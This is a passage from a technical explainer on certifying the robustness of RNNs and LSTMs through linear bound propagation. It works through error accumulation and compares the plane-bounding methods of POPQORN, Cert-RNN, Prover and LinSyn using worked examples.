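\gamma_j^U = \Lambda^{(1)} W_h\, h^{(0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{m} \left( \Lambda^{(t)} W_x\, x_0^{(t)} + \varepsilon \lVert \Lambda^{(t)} W_x \rVert_q + \Lambda^{(t)} b + a^{(t)} \delta^{(t)} \right) + b_j.
$$

For the lower bound, the verifier selects the opposite lines and subtracts the $\varepsilon$ terms. If the attacker may change only one frame, only that frame keeps its $\varepsilon$ term.

This last step is exact. For every $s$, some allowed change reaches $\varepsilon \lVert s \rVert_q$, and because each frame has its own ball, the attacker can reach the worst case in all frames at once. All the looseness in $\gamma_j^U$ therefore comes from the earlier substitutions. If the allowed inputs form a different set, the verifier has to maximize the same linear function over that set.

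Ryou and colleagues describe back-substitution as an approximate way to solve a linear program. The only intervals it uses are the limits on the inputs, whereas an exact solver could also use the interval that DeepPoly stores for every intermediate variable. Back-substitution can therefore miss the best bound that the stored inequalities allow, but it needs only matrix multiplications and sign checks.

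### Intervals first

The derivation started with the lines already in place. A line that bounds tanh on $[-0.5, 0.5]$ may cross it on a wider interval, so the verifier needs a sound interval for each pre-activation before it can place any lines. It computes these intervals by running the same back-substitution at every step.

At step one, $y^{(1)}$ depends only on the first frame and the constant initial state, so its intervals follow directly. The verifier then places the lines for step one. Next, it treats each entry of $y^{(2)}$ like a final score and substitutes back through step one to get the intervals for step two. It repeats this process through step $m$, then bounds the margin. Lin and Hong call the forward computation of intervals *abstract bound propagation* and the computation of the output bounds *backward bound propagation*.

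Because the verifier goes back to the first frame each time, the number of passes grows quadratically with the number of frames $m$. The intervals at step $t$ require passes through $t-1$ earlier steps, and the final margin requires $m$ more, for a total of $m(m+1)/2$. Four frames need 10 passes and 14 frames need 105. Propagating boxes forward would avoid the repeated passes, but the intervals would usually be wider, and so would the gaps between the lines placed on them.

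The intervals also depend on $\varepsilon$, so every slope and constant in the closing formula does too. There is no formula for the largest radius the verifier can certify, so Ko and colleagues search for it, computing new intervals and new planes at every radius they try.

### One unit, two steps

A network with a single hidden unit and no weights shows all the parts together. Let

$$
h^{(t)} = \tanh(h^{(t-1)} + x^{(t)}), \qquad h^{(0)} = 0, \qquad x^{(1)}, x^{(2)} \in [-0.5, 0.5].
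$$

At step one, the pre-activation is $x^{(1)}$, with interval $[-0.5, 0.5]$. On an interval $[-r, r]$, tanh is least steep at the two ends. A line with this slope that touches the curve at the right end lies above it everywhere on the interval, and a parallel line that touches it at the left end lies below. For $r = 0.5$ this gives

$$
0.786\,x^{(1)} - 0.069 \;\le\; h^{(1)} \;\le\; 0.786\,x^{(1)} + 0.069,
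$$

so $h^{(1)}$ lies between −0.462 and 0.462. The pre-activation at step two, $v = h^{(1)} + x^{(2)}$, then lies between −0.962 and 0.962, and the same construction encloses $h^{(2)}$ within $0.445v \pm 0.317$. Both coefficients in the upper line are positive, so the verifier substitutes the upper line for $h^{(1)}$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h^{(2)} &\le 0.445\,(0.786\,x^{(1)} + 0.069 + x^{(2)}) + 0.317 \\
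&= 0.350\,x^{(1)} + 0.445\,x^{(2)} + 0.348.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two terms are the influence of the input. In this bound, the second frame has more influence than the first, because the first passes through two tanh functions. The constant 0.348 is accumulated relaxation error. When both inputs are zero, the true value of $h^{(2)}$ is zero, but the bound still allows 0.348. Of this, 0.317 comes from the lines at step two, and the other 0.031 is the error of 0.069 from step one multiplied by the slope 0.445 at step two.

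This error does not affect every question about the network. The largest value of the bound is 0.745, at $x^{(1)} = x^{(2)} = 0.5$, which is also the true maximum of $h^{(2)}$ because both lines touch the curve at that input. A box would give the same maximum.

The error appears when the worst case lies elsewhere. Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on $h^{(2)} - h^{(1)}$. After the first substitution, $h^{(1)}$ has the coefficient $0.445 - 1 = -0.555$. It is negative, so the verifier now uses the lower line at step one and gets

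$$
h^{(2)} - h^{(1)} \le -0.437\,x^{(1)} + 0.445\,x^{(2)} + 0.356.
$$

The largest value of this bound is 0.796, at $x^{(1)} = -0.5$ and $x^{(2)} = 0.5$. The true maximum is 0.500, and separate intervals for the two variables give 1.207. Substituting for the two occurrences of $h^{(1)}$ separately, one with the upper line and one with the lower, would have given 0.858.

### How the error builds up

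We can extend the example to a third time step, with $x^{(3)}$ in the same interval. The table shows where the constant in the upper bound on $h^{(t)}$ comes from.

| Step | Interval of the pre-activation | Slope | New error | Error carried over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.500 | 0.786 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.069 |
| 2 | ±0.962 | 0.445 | 0.317 | 0.031 | 0.348 |
| 3 | ±1.245 | 0.283 | 0.495 | 0.098 | 0.593 |

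The total error keeps growing even though each step multiplies the old error by a slope below 1, because the intervals get wider and the linear bounds are looser on wider intervals. For small $r$, the new error from bounding tanh on $[-r, r]$ is about $\tfrac23 r^3$, so doubling the interval's width makes the error about eight times as large. Where the curve bends at the middle of the interval, as tanh does away from zero, the gap between the best upper and lower lines grows with the square of the width.

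An early error therefore enters the final bound directly, through the coefficients that later steps apply to it. It can also widen the intervals at later steps, which forces the verifier to use looser lines there. Both effects occur in general, but the second is absent in the scalar example because the intervals happen to be exact, and their widening reflects the real range of the state. When Lin and Hong tighten one neuron's interval, they recompute the intervals at all later steps. They process the selected neurons in time order because an early improvement can help at every later step.

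For the direct effect there is an exact formula. Take any allowed input $X$ and run the network on it. At each unit, measure the vertical gap between the curve and the selected line at the pre-activation that actually occurs. The difference between the linear upper bound and the true score is then

$$
z_j^U(X) - z_j(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \sum_k \left| a_k^{(t)} \right| \cdot \text{gap}_k^{(t)}(X).
$$

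All the terms are non-negative, so the errors of different units never cancel. Cancellation can still shrink the coefficients, because $a_k^{(t)}$ is a sum over all the paths from unit $k$ to the score, and these paths may have opposite signs. A box adds up absolute values at every layer, which prevents this cancellation.

The coefficients come from the recursion $a^{(t-1)} = (a^{(t)} \odot \lambda^{(t)})\, W_h$. With one unit and recurrent weight $w$, each step multiplies the error from earlier steps by $|w|$ times the slope of that step's line, so the error grows when this factor is above 1. With $w = 3$ and each input varying by 0.01 around zero, the total error is 0.00004 at step two, 0.0016 at step three, 0.041 at step four and 0.47 at step five. With $w = 0.5$, it stays near 0.00001 however long the sequence is.

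The network with $w = 3$ would be hard to certify even with perfect bounds, since changes of 0.01 in the inputs can move its state to 0.82 by step five. The coefficients that carry the error forward also carry the input's influence, so a large coefficient on an early frame may mean that the verifier has lost precision or that the network is sensitive to that frame.

### The same procedure in an LSTM

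An LSTM passes two state vectors from each step to the next, so the expression at each step can contain both $h^{(t)}$ and $c^{(t)}$. The verifier starts from the margin or a score, which contains only the last hidden state, and goes back through one LSTM step as follows.

The verifier first replaces each $h_k^{(t)} = \sigma(o_k)\tanh(c_k^{(t)})$ with a bounding plane $A\,o_k + B\,c_k^{(t)} + C$, chosen by the sign of the coefficient on $h_k^{(t)}$. It adds the resulting coefficient on $c_k^{(t)}$ to any left from the later time step. It then splits the cell state into its two products, $\sigma(f_k)\,c_k^{(t-1)}$ and $\sigma(i_k)\tanh(g_k)$, and replaces both with their upper planes or both with their lower planes, depending on the sign of the combined coefficient. Finally, it replaces the four pre-activations with their weighted sums. The expression now contains $x^{(t)}$, $h^{(t-1)}$ and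 $c^{(t-1)}$, and the verifier repeats the procedure one step earlier.

In Ko and colleagues' derivation, the new coefficients on the previous hidden state are

$$
a^{(t-1)} = r_o U_o + r_f U_f + r_i U_i + r_g U_g,
$$

where $U$ is the part of each gate's weight matrix that multiplies $h^{(t-1)}$, and $r$ is the row of coefficients that the planes give to that gate's pre-activations. The four contributions go into one sum, so opposite effects of the same hidden unit on different gates can cancel. The closing formula keeps its form, with an additional term for the initial cell state.

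Bounding each product requires intervals for both factors, so the forward half has to bound the cell state as well as the gates. At each step, the verifier bounds the pre-activations, places the planes for the two products in the cell state, bounds the new cell state, and then places the plane for the hidden state. Finding the planes is an optimization problem, which Ko and colleagues solve by gradient descent and Ryou and colleagues solve by linear programming on sample points.

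As Ko and colleagues point out, a verifier can always bound the product with horizontal planes at its largest and smallest values. Their slopes are zero, so the product loses every relation to earlier variables and keeps only an interval, as in a box.

The toy cell of Ryou and colleagues, with one input $x$ between −1.2 and 1.2, shows an LSTM margin going all the way back to the input. It has two hidden units, which are also its two scores, and no earlier state, so the forget product disappears. For unit 1, the pre-activations are all equal to $x$, and for unit 2 they are all equal to $0.5x + 1$. The verifier has to show that $h_2 - h_1 > 0$. It uses lower planes for unit 2, which has a positive coefficient, and upper planes for unit 1:

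$$
\begin{aligned}
h_2 &\ge 0.04\,o_2 + 0.46\,c_2 + 0.01, & c_2 &\ge 0.07\,i_2 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.09, \\
h_1 &\le -0.09\,o_1 + 0.66\,c_1 + 0.14, & c_1 &\le -0.04\,i_1 + 0.38\,g_1 + 0.25.
\end{aligned}
$$

Substituting these planes and then the pre-activations gives $h_2 - h_1 \ge -0.036x - 0.057$. The right side is smallest at $x = 1.2$, where it equals −0.10. Ryou and colleagues report −0.11, and rounding in the printed coefficients can explain the difference. Separate intervals for the two scores would guarantee only −0.30, even if each interval were exact, because the bound subtracts $h_1$ at $x = 1.2$ from $h_2$ at $x = -1.2$.

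The interval that Ryou and colleagues give for $c_2$ in the example, $[-0.79, 0.62]$, can't be right, because $c_2$ is 0.77 at $x = 1.2$. The lower plane for $h_2$ fails on part of that interval but is valid on the true range of $c_2$, from 0.23 to 0.77, so the interval is probably a misprint that didn't affect the planes.

At $x = 1.2$ the true margin is 0.10, so the bound from the planes is loose by 0.20. The formula for the accumulated error also applies to planes and shows where this looseness arises.

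| Plane | Gap at $x = 1.2$ | Size of its coefficient | Loss in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower plane for $h_2$ | 0.110 | 1 | 0.110 |
| Lower plane for $c_2$ | 0.133 | 0.46 | 0.061 |
| Upper plane for $h_1$ | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Upper plane for $c_1$ | 0.017 | 0.66 | 0.011 |

The largest gap is in the cell state of unit 2, but the tanh and output gate that follow reduce its effect by more than half. A tighter plane for $h_2$ alone could raise the bound at this input by at most 0.110, which is barely enough to make it positive.

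### When an LSTM damps the error

An error can pass from one time step to the next by two routes. It can go from cell state to cell state through the forget gate, or through the hidden state, which enters all four gates at the next step. If the intervals are narrow, the slopes of good planes are close to the partial derivatives of the products, which show how strongly each route passes on a small error.

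| From | To | Factor | Upper limit on its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c^{(t-1)}$ | $c^{(t)}$ | $\sigma(f)$ | 1 |
| $f$ | $c^{(t)}$ | $\sigma(f)(1-\sigma(f))\,c^{(t-1)}$ | $\lvert c^{(t-1)}\rvert / 4$ |
| $i$ | $c^{(t)}$ | $\sigma(i)(1-\sigma(i))\tanh(g)$ | 1/4 |
| $g$ | $c^{(t)}$ | $\sigma(i)(1-\tanh^2(g))$ | 1 |
| $o$ | $h^{(t)}$ | $\sigma(o)(1-\sigma(o))\tanh(c^{(t)})$ | 1/4 |
| $c^{(t)}$ | $h^{(t)}$ | $\sigma(o)(1-\tanh^2(c^{(t)}))$ | 1 |

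Along the first route, a step can only preserve or reduce the error. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of an error remains if the forget gate stays at 0.5, but 60% remains if it stays at 0.95. The forget gate lets an LSTM retain information from an early frame for a long time, and it keeps the early bounding errors in the same entry of the cell state for equally long.

Along the second route, the recurrent weights multiply the error before it reaches a gate, so large weights can enlarge it. The forget gate can enlarge it further. Each step adds less than 1 to the size of a cell state entry, but over many steps the entry can grow well beyond 1. If an entry reaches 8, an error in the forget gate's pre-activation can double on its way into the next cell state. A saturated gate, with a value close to 0 or 1, shrinks the error because its sigmoid is almost flat.

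These factors assume narrow intervals. When the intervals are wide, the verifier often has to use flatter planes, which pass on less of the old error but add more of their own. In the limiting case, horizontal planes pass on none of the earlier error but add an error as large as the whole range of the product. A bound can therefore be loose even when little error is carried forward. At step three of the scalar example, the slope has fallen to 0.283, and the error from the first two steps contributes only 0.098 of the 0.593.

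## How are the products inside an LSTM cell enclosed between planes?

Back-substitution through an LSTM needs two planes for every gate product, one below and one above. Write $f(x,y) = \sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ and $g(x,y) = \sigma(x)\,y$ for the two kinds of product. Here $x$ and $y$ are the two inputs of a product, such as an output gate's pre-activation and a cell state, and not frames or classes. The verifier already has an interval for each of them, and the two intervals span a rectangle $R = [l_x, u_x] \times [l_y, u_y]$. In the usual formulation, the best lower plane for $f$ solves

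$$
\min_{A,B,C} \iint_R \big( f(x,y) - (Ax + By + C) \big)\,dx\,dy
\quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax + By + C \le f(x,y) \text{ on all of } R.
$$

The lower plane leaves the smallest possible volume between itself and the surface. A plane's average height over a rectangle equals its height at the centre, so this is the sound lower plane that is highest at the centre. The upper plane is the sound one that is lowest there.

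### Why no formula gives the best plane

The problem has only three unknowns and a linear objective, but it is difficult because it has infinitely many constraints, one for each point of the rectangle. If the surface were bowl-shaped, the best lower plane would be the tangent plane at the centre, which we could write down at once. If it were dome-shaped, the best lower plane would rest on corners.

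Gate products are mostly neither. The sign of the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, the *Hessian*, shows how a surface bends. With $s = \sigma(x)$ and $t = \tanh(y)$, the determinant for $f$ works out as

$$
s^2(1-s)(1-t^2)\left[\, t^2(3s-1) - (1-s) \,\right].
$$

Where the Hessian determinant of $f$ is negative, the surface is a saddle, which curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another. The determinant is positive only for $x > 0$ and $t^2 > (1-s)/(3s-1)$. In that region, $f$ is a dome for positive $y$ and a bowl for negative $y$. At $x = 1.1$, for example, the region starts at $|y| \approx 0.48$. The determinant for $g$ is $-(s(1-s))^2$, so its surface is a saddle everywhere.

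A simpler case with one variable shows why the equations have no neat solution. On $[-1, 2]$, the lower line for tanh with the least area passes through the right end of the curve and touches it again at a point $v$ where

$$
\tanh 2 - \tanh v = (1 - \tanh^2 v)(2 - v).
$$

The unknown appears both inside and outside the exponentials in tanh, so we solve for it numerically and get $v \approx -0.77$. Ryou and colleagues say that the best lines for sigmoid and tanh have closed forms, in contrast to the best planes for the gate products. This is true of the lines whenever the interval lies on one side of zero, but not in this example. Along each edge of the rectangle, a gate product is a straight line or a scaled sigmoid or tanh curve, so its best plane can involve the same kind of equation. Ryou and colleagues count six unknowns for the lower plane of $f$: three coefficients, the two coordinates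 of a point in the rectangle, and a multiplier for the constraint.

### Gradient search and case analysis

In POPQORN, Ko and colleagues find the planes by solving a constrained optimization problem with gradient descent. A solution always exists, since suitable horizontal planes satisfy the constraints. A network with 32 units and four frames has 384 gate products, which need 768 planes, and POPQORN must recompute them all for every perturbation radius it tries. Ryou and colleagues object that this is slow and may not converge to the best plane.

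POPQORN uses intervals to place its planes, but the planes have slopes in both inputs and carry the relations between variables backwards. Du and colleagues' different objection, that POPQORN loses these relations because it relies on interval arithmetic, is therefore inaccurate.

Cert-RNN, the zonotope verifier of Du and colleagues, replaces the search with formulas. Its planes must be parallel, which makes the problem narrower. A coarse version, Cert-RNN-Pre, first encloses the sigmoid and the tanh between lines, then encloses the product of the results. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two factors, with intervals $[l_p, u_p]$ and $[l_q, u_q]$ and midpoints $\bar p$ and $\bar q$. Then

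$$
pq = \bar q\,p + \bar p\,q - \bar p\,\bar q + (p - \bar p)(q - \bar q).
$$

The last term is the only nonlinear one, and it stays within $\pm\tfrac14 (u_p - l_p)(u_q - l_q)$. Replacing it with each of these limits gives the two planes, which are $\tfrac12 (u_p - l_p)(u_q - l_q)$ apart, half the area of the rectangle for $p$ and $q$.

Du and colleagues consider the coarse version needlessly imprecise, because bounding the activations and the multiplication separately adds error at each stage. Their full version treats the gate product as one function and chooses the coefficients by case. The product $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ has nine cases, depending on the endpoints of both intervals, while $\sigma(x)\,y$ has only three, because the sigmoid is never negative and only the interval of $y$ matters. A verifier can evaluate these formulas without a solver or iteration.

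Formulas of this kind may not be the tightest available. Du and colleagues define the tightest zonotope enclosure as the one with the smallest gap between its parallel planes, but their lines for tanh do not have the smallest possible gap when the interval extends to both sides of zero. On $[-2, 2]$, their lines have the chord's slope of 0.48 and lie 0.28 above and below the chord. Lines with a slope of 0.58 also enclose the curve, and they lie only 0.20 above and below a parallel line through the origin.

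In experiments on handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes, Cert-RNN's advantage over POPQORN was much smaller on LSTMs with four or seven layers than on those with one or two. With 32 units and one layer, Cert-RNN's average certified radius was 0.0187, 23% larger than POPQORN's 0.0152. With seven layers it was 0.0056, 4% larger than POPQORN's 0.0054. The two verifiers also differ in how they carry the planes through the network, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the planes.

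### Prover's planes from sample points

Prover, the verifier of Ryou and colleagues, keeps the original problem with free slopes but enforces the constraint at only 100 points. To find a lower plane for $f$, it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws 100 points $(x_i, y_i)$ uniformly at random from the rectangle and computes $f$ at each.
2. It solves the linear program below for a candidate plane.
3. It finds the point of the whole rectangle where the candidate violates the constraint most.
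4. It lowers the candidate by the size of that violation, without changing its slopes.

The linear program is

$$
\max_{A,B,C} \sum_{i=1}^{100} (A x_i + B y_i + C)
\quad \text{subject to} \quad A x_i + B y_i + C \le f(x_i, y_i) \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, 100.
$$

Ryou and colleagues minimize the sum of the gaps between the surface and the plane at the samples. Because the values of $f$ at the samples are fixed, this is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the plane's heights there, which is 100 times its height at the average position of the samples. That position typically differs from the centre of the rectangle by about 3% of the side length in each direction, so the program maximizes the plane's height at a slightly wrong place. With three unknowns and 100 inequalities, a standard solver (Prover uses Gurobi) finds the exact optimum quickly.

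The candidate is below the surface at every sample but may rise above it elsewhere, and corners are the likeliest places. If we scale the rectangle to a unit square, there is an even chance that none of 100 random points lies within 0.09 of a given corner. The last two steps repair this. Let

$$
\Delta = \min_{(x,y) \in R} \big( f(x,y) - (Ax + By + C) \big),
$$

and replace $C$ by $C + \Delta$. The candidate touches the surface at one or more samples, or the program could have raised it further, so $\Delta$ is never positive and the plane never moves up. For an upper plane all the signs are reversed.

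The sampling approach comes from earlier work on certifying image classifiers against geometric changes. In that work, the final shift required a computationally intensive *branch-and-bound* search, which splits the region repeatedly until it has narrowed down the worst violation. Ryou and colleagues found that a short list of points is enough for the LSTM products.

### Where the worst violation can be

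Write $F(x,y) = f(x,y) - (Ax + By + C)$. By Fermat's theorem on stationary points, a differentiable function can have a minimum in the interior of a rectangle only where both partial derivatives are zero. On an edge, away from the corners, the derivative along the edge has to be zero. The minimum of $F$ is therefore at a corner or at one of these stationary points. With $s$ and $t$ as before, the derivatives are

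$$
\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} = s(1-s)\,t - A, \qquad
\frac{\partial F}{\partial y} = s(1-t^2) - B.
$$

On the two edges where $x$ is constant, $s$ is a known number, and $\partial F/\partial y = 0$ gives $t = \pm\sqrt{1 - B/s}$. On the two edges where $y$ is constant, $t$ is known, and $\partial F/\partial x = 0$ becomes the quadratic equation $s(1-s) = A/t$. (If $t = 0$, the product is zero all along the edge, and only the corners matter.)

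In the interior both derivatives must be zero at once. The condition on $y$ gives $t^2 = 1 - B/s$. We square the condition on $x$, which gives $s^2(1-s)^2 t^2 = A^2$, and substitute for $t^2$:

$$
s(1-s)^2(s - B) = A^2.
$$

Multiplying out gives a quartic in $s$ alone:

$$
s^4 - (2+B)\,s^3 + (1+2B)\,s^2 - B s - A^2 = 0.
$$

A quartic has at most four real roots. For each root between $\sigma(l_x)$ and $\sigma(u_x)$, the first condition gives $t = A/(s(1-s))$, and the verifier checks whether the corresponding $y$ lies in its interval. The verifier examines at most 16 points: four corners, two on each edge and four inside. $\Delta$ is the smallest value of $F$ at these points.

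The verifier can often avoid solving the quartic by checking the Hessian. Subtracting a plane doesn't change second derivatives, so $F$ has the same Hessian as $f$ and can't have an interior minimum where the surface is a saddle or a dome. For a lower plane, the verifier therefore needs to check interior points only if the rectangle reaches into the bowl-shaped region, where $x > 0$ and $y < 0$.

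The check is simpler for $\sigma(x)\,y$. Let $G(x,y) = \sigma(x)\,y - (Ax + By + C)$ and $s = \sigma(x)$. Since $G$ is linear in $y$, its extremes on the edges with constant $x$ are at the corners. On the edges with constant $y$, the stationary points satisfy $s(1-s) = A/y$, which gives at most two per edge. In the interior, the second derivative in $y$ is zero, so the Hessian determinant is $-(s(1-s))^2$. This is always negative, so any interior stationary point is a saddle point rather than a minimum or maximum. That leaves at most eight points to check, the four corners and two on each edge with constant $y$.

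The toy cell from the previous section can serve as a test for $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$. Its lower plane for $h_2$ is $0.04\,o_2 + 0.46\,c_2 + 0.01$, with $o_2$ between 0.4 and 1.6. For $c_2$ we use the true range, from 0.23 to 0.77. The list of candidates for the worst violation contains six points:

| Location | $(o_2, c_2)$ | Height of the surface above the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | (0.4, 0.23) | 0.0035 |
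| Corner | (0.4, 0.77) | 0.0071 |
| Corner | (1.6, 0.23) | 0.0083 |
| Corner | (1.6, 0.77) | 0.1101 |
| Edge $o_2 = 0.4$ | (0.4, 0.52) | 0.0208 |
| Edge $c_2 = 0.23$ | (1.21, 0.23) | 0.0099 |

The stationary points of the other two edges lie outside the rectangle. The quartic has the roots −0.003, 0.472, 0.940 and 1.051, none of which lies in the range of $\sigma(o_2)$, 0.599 to 0.832, so it gives no further points to check. All six heights are positive, so the plane is sound on this rectangle. It could rise by at most 0.0035, which is within the rounding of its printed coefficients.

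### A shift worked by hand

Our example is $g(x,y) = \sigma(x)\,y$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and $y$ in $[1, 2]$. To keep the arithmetic short, we start from the tangent plane at the centre $(0, 1.5)$ instead of a linear program. There $g = 0.75$, the slope in $x$ is $0.25 \times 1.5 = 0.375$ and the slope in $y$ is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so the plane is $0.75 + 0.375x + 0.5(y - 1.5) = 0.375x + 0.5y$.

The surface crosses this plane, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. On the edge $y = 1$, a stationary point would need $s(1-s) = 0.375$, but $s(1-s)$ never exceeds 0.25. On the edge $y = 2$ the equation is $s(1-s) = 0.1875$, with solutions $s = 0.25$ and $s = 0.75$. These correspond to $x \approx \pm 1.10$, just outside the interval. Only the corners remain:

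| Corner $(x, y)$ | $\sigma(x)\,y$ | Tangent plane | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0.269 | 0.125 | 0.144 |
| (−1, 2) | 0.538 | 0.625 | −0.087 |
| (1, 1) | 0.731 | 0.875 | −0.144 |
| (1, 2) | 1.462 | 1.375 | 0.087 |

The plane is too high by 0.144 at $(1, 1)$ and too low by 0.144 at $(-1, 1)$. Shifting it down and up by these amounts gives

$$
0.375x + 0.5y - 0.144 \;\le\; \sigma(x)\,y \;\le\; 0.375x + 0.5y + 0.144.
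$$

The two planes are 0.288 apart everywhere. A box would use the interval from 0.269 to 1.462, which is 1.19 wide.

The shift makes any plane sound, but the gap still depends on the slopes. With the tangent plane, the violation at $(1, 1)$ determines how far the lower plane must drop, which leaves it 0.057 lower than necessary at $(-1, 2)$. If we reduce the slope in $x$ to 0.347, both corners need the same shift of 0.116, and the gap between the planes narrows to 0.231. No other pair has a smaller average gap. The centre is halfway between $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, so a sound lower plane can't be higher there than the average of 0.731 and 0.538. The centre is also halfway between the other two corners, so a sound upper plane can't be lower there than the average of the product's values at those corners.

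A linear program with very few samples falls between these results. Given only the four points with $x = \pm 0.5$ and $y = 1.25$ or $1.75$, one optimal plane is $0.367x + 0.5y - 0.031$. It touches the surface at two samples but lies 0.106 above it at $(1, 1)$. The shift lowers the constant to −0.136. The next table compares the enclosures, including Cert-RNN's coarse method with the exact sigmoid range.

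| Enclosure of $\sigma(x)\,y$ | Slope in $x$ | Slope in $y$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | 0 | 1.193 |
| Shifted tangent plane | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.288 |
| Linear program with four samples, then shift | 0.367 | 0.5 | 0.273 |
| Cert-RNN-Pre | 0.347 | 0.5 | 0.252 |
| Smallest average gap | 0.347 | 0.5 | 0.231 |

The coarse method does well here. Separate approximations add only 9% to the error on this rectangle, because the sigmoid is nearly straight between −1 and 1. The increase would be larger for wide intervals, and Du and colleagues warn that separate approximations double the error of a product like this one.

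### What the convergence theorem promises

Ryou and colleagues adapt a theorem from the earlier work on images. Let $L$ be the volume between a lower plane and the surface, $L_N$ its value for the plane that the method finds from $N$ samples, and $L^*$ the smallest value that any sound plane can reach. The theorem states that for every $\delta > 0$ there is a number $N_\delta$ such that

$$
|L_N - L^*| < \delta \quad \text{for every } N > N_\delta, \text{ with high probability.}
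$$

The same holds for upper planes. The shift guarantees soundness for any number of samples, independently of this theorem, which concerns only tightness in the limit. The theorem gives no formula for $N_\delta$ and no rate of convergence, so it doesn't establish how tight the planes are with the 100 samples that Prover uses.

The size of the shift limits how loose each plane can be. Every sound plane satisfies the linear program's constraints, so none can be higher than the candidate at the average sample position. After the shift, Prover's plane is therefore at most $|\Delta|$ below the best sound plane at that position. In the example with four samples, the shift was 0.106, but the actual gap was only 0.021. A verifier could draw more samples when the shift is large.

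The coefficients also don't necessarily converge when the volume does. In the worked example, the best lower plane is not unique. Its slope in $x$ can be anything from 0.236 to 0.393, provided the slope in $y$ changes with it, from 0.278 to 0.593. All these planes leave the same volume, and the random position of the samples determines which one the program returns. Back-substitution multiplies later coefficients by these slopes, so two runs can find equally tight planes and still reach different margins.

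The evidence that 100 samples suffice is empirical and fairly limited. Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on ten MNIST images, each split into seven slices, and perturbed one slice at a time. Prover, with single planes, certified a larger radius than POPQORN for every slice. Part of the difference may be due to POPQORN's stricter test of the final scores rather than to better planes.

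### What soundness assumes about the arithmetic

The proof that the shifted plane is sound assumes that the roots of the quadratic and quartic equations, and the value of $F$ at each root, are computed exactly. Prover runs on PyTorch, a neural network library that uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. PyTorch's default 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits.

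Errors in the linear program are harmless, because the shift makes even a slightly wrong plane sound. Rounding matters from the third step on. An error in $\Delta$ can leave the plane slightly above the surface, and the verifier can miss a stationary point if rounding turns a small positive number under a square root into a negative one. This second error has little effect, because when the number under the root is close to zero, two stationary points almost coincide and $F$ barely changes between them. Strongly saturated gates need more care, because for $x$ above about 18 the 32-bit sigmoid is exactly 1, and the formula that recovers $x$ from $s$ divides by zero.

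Even with perfect planes, back-substitution sums hundreds of products for every bound, and each addition can round in the wrong direction. Ryou and colleagues discuss floating-point errors only for the speech preprocessing, where they use a threshold of $10^{-5}$ to keep the lower bound on a squared value from becoming negative before the logarithm. They don't extend the soundness proof to rounding in the LSTM.

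The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as some verifiers for feedforward networks do. A precaution that needs less computation would be to lower each plane a little further and require a margin of, for example, $10^{-4}$ rather than any positive margin. Prover's refinement stops as soon as the bound on the margin is positive, so some of its certificates may have very small margins. An error of $10^{-6}$ could invalidate one of those, but not a certificate with a margin of 0.01. Prover's certificates are proofs about the network in real arithmetic, provided that rounding errors are smaller than the margin.

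### Bounds for arbitrary activations

Prover's list of stationary points is specific to sigmoid and tanh, so the equations have to be derived again for any other activation function. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) automates this work. It takes only the function's definition and an interval for each input, and returns a lower and an upper plane. Like Prover, it starts with a linear program on sample points, but it spaces the points evenly and uses the exact formula for the volume under the plane.

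LinSyn then estimates the worst violation with L-BFGS-B, an optimizer that follows the gradient to a nearby minimum. The estimate is usually within $10^{-8}$ of the true value, but this isn't guaranteed because the optimizer can stop at the wrong minimum. LinSyn therefore shifts the plane by the estimate plus a margin of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ and passes it to dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities. dReal searches for a point where the plane violates its constraint or comes within $10^{-7}$ of doing so. It computes intervals for the violation over the whole rectangle and keeps splitting the rectangle where they are too wide to decide. If it rules out such a point in every piece, the plane is sound. If an undecided piece becomes too small to split, LinSyn shifts the plane by another $10^{-6}$ and tries again. The procedure usually takes less than a hundredth of a second for a pair of planes.

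The allowance loosens the planes by about a millionth, which is negligible next to gaps of 0.2 or more. With it, a plane is sound even if the list of stationary points is incomplete. However, the proof covers only the planes, not the rounding in the back-substitution that follows.

Paulsen and Wang illustrate the procedure with an upper line for the sigmoid on $[-1, 3.5]$ and samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The solution of the linear program meets the curve at 0.25 and 1.5. Between those points the curve rises as much as 0.016 above the line, so LinSyn would have to raise the line by slightly more than that. The paper prints the line $0.104x + 0.649$, which can't be the solution because it is below the curve at the sample 1.5.

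For LSTMs, they tested sentence classifiers with 64 hidden units, trained on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The attacker could change each value in the first word's vector by up to 0.04 but could not change any other word. This attack is much weaker than one on the whole sentence, so the high certified fractions below are only weak evidence of robustness to changes throughout the text. For each network, they drew 100 test sentences and discarded those it misclassified.

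The table names the baseline in each row. AutoLiRPA is a general verification tool that breaks a function into simple operations and bounds each one separately. Two of the networks replace a standard activation. One uses *hard tanh*, a version of tanh made of straight line segments, and the other uses the *log-log* function, an S-shaped curve similar to the sigmoid.

| LSTM activations | Baseline | Certified by baseline | Certified by LinSyn | Baseline time | LinSyn time |
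|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid and tanh | AutoLiRPA | 93% | 91% | 37 s | 1,074 s |
| Sigmoid and tanh | POPQORN | 93% | 90% | 1,517 s | 1,074 s |
| Log-log | AutoLiRPA | 16% | 82% | 1,072 s | 2,859 s |
| Hard tanh | AutoLiRPA | Not supported | 64% | – | 2,300 s |

LinSyn is most useful for unusual activations. With the log-log function, it certified five times as many sentences as AutoLiRPA did. For the standard LSTM, it offers no gain in precision. In Paulsen and Wang's results it is slightly less accurate than POPQORN's handcrafted bounds, although their introduction says it is at least as accurate. They also report both 91% and 90% for LinSyn on the standard LSTM, with the same running time. The tests used at most 100 sentences, so a difference of two or three percentage points amounts to two or three sentences and doesn't establish a ranking.

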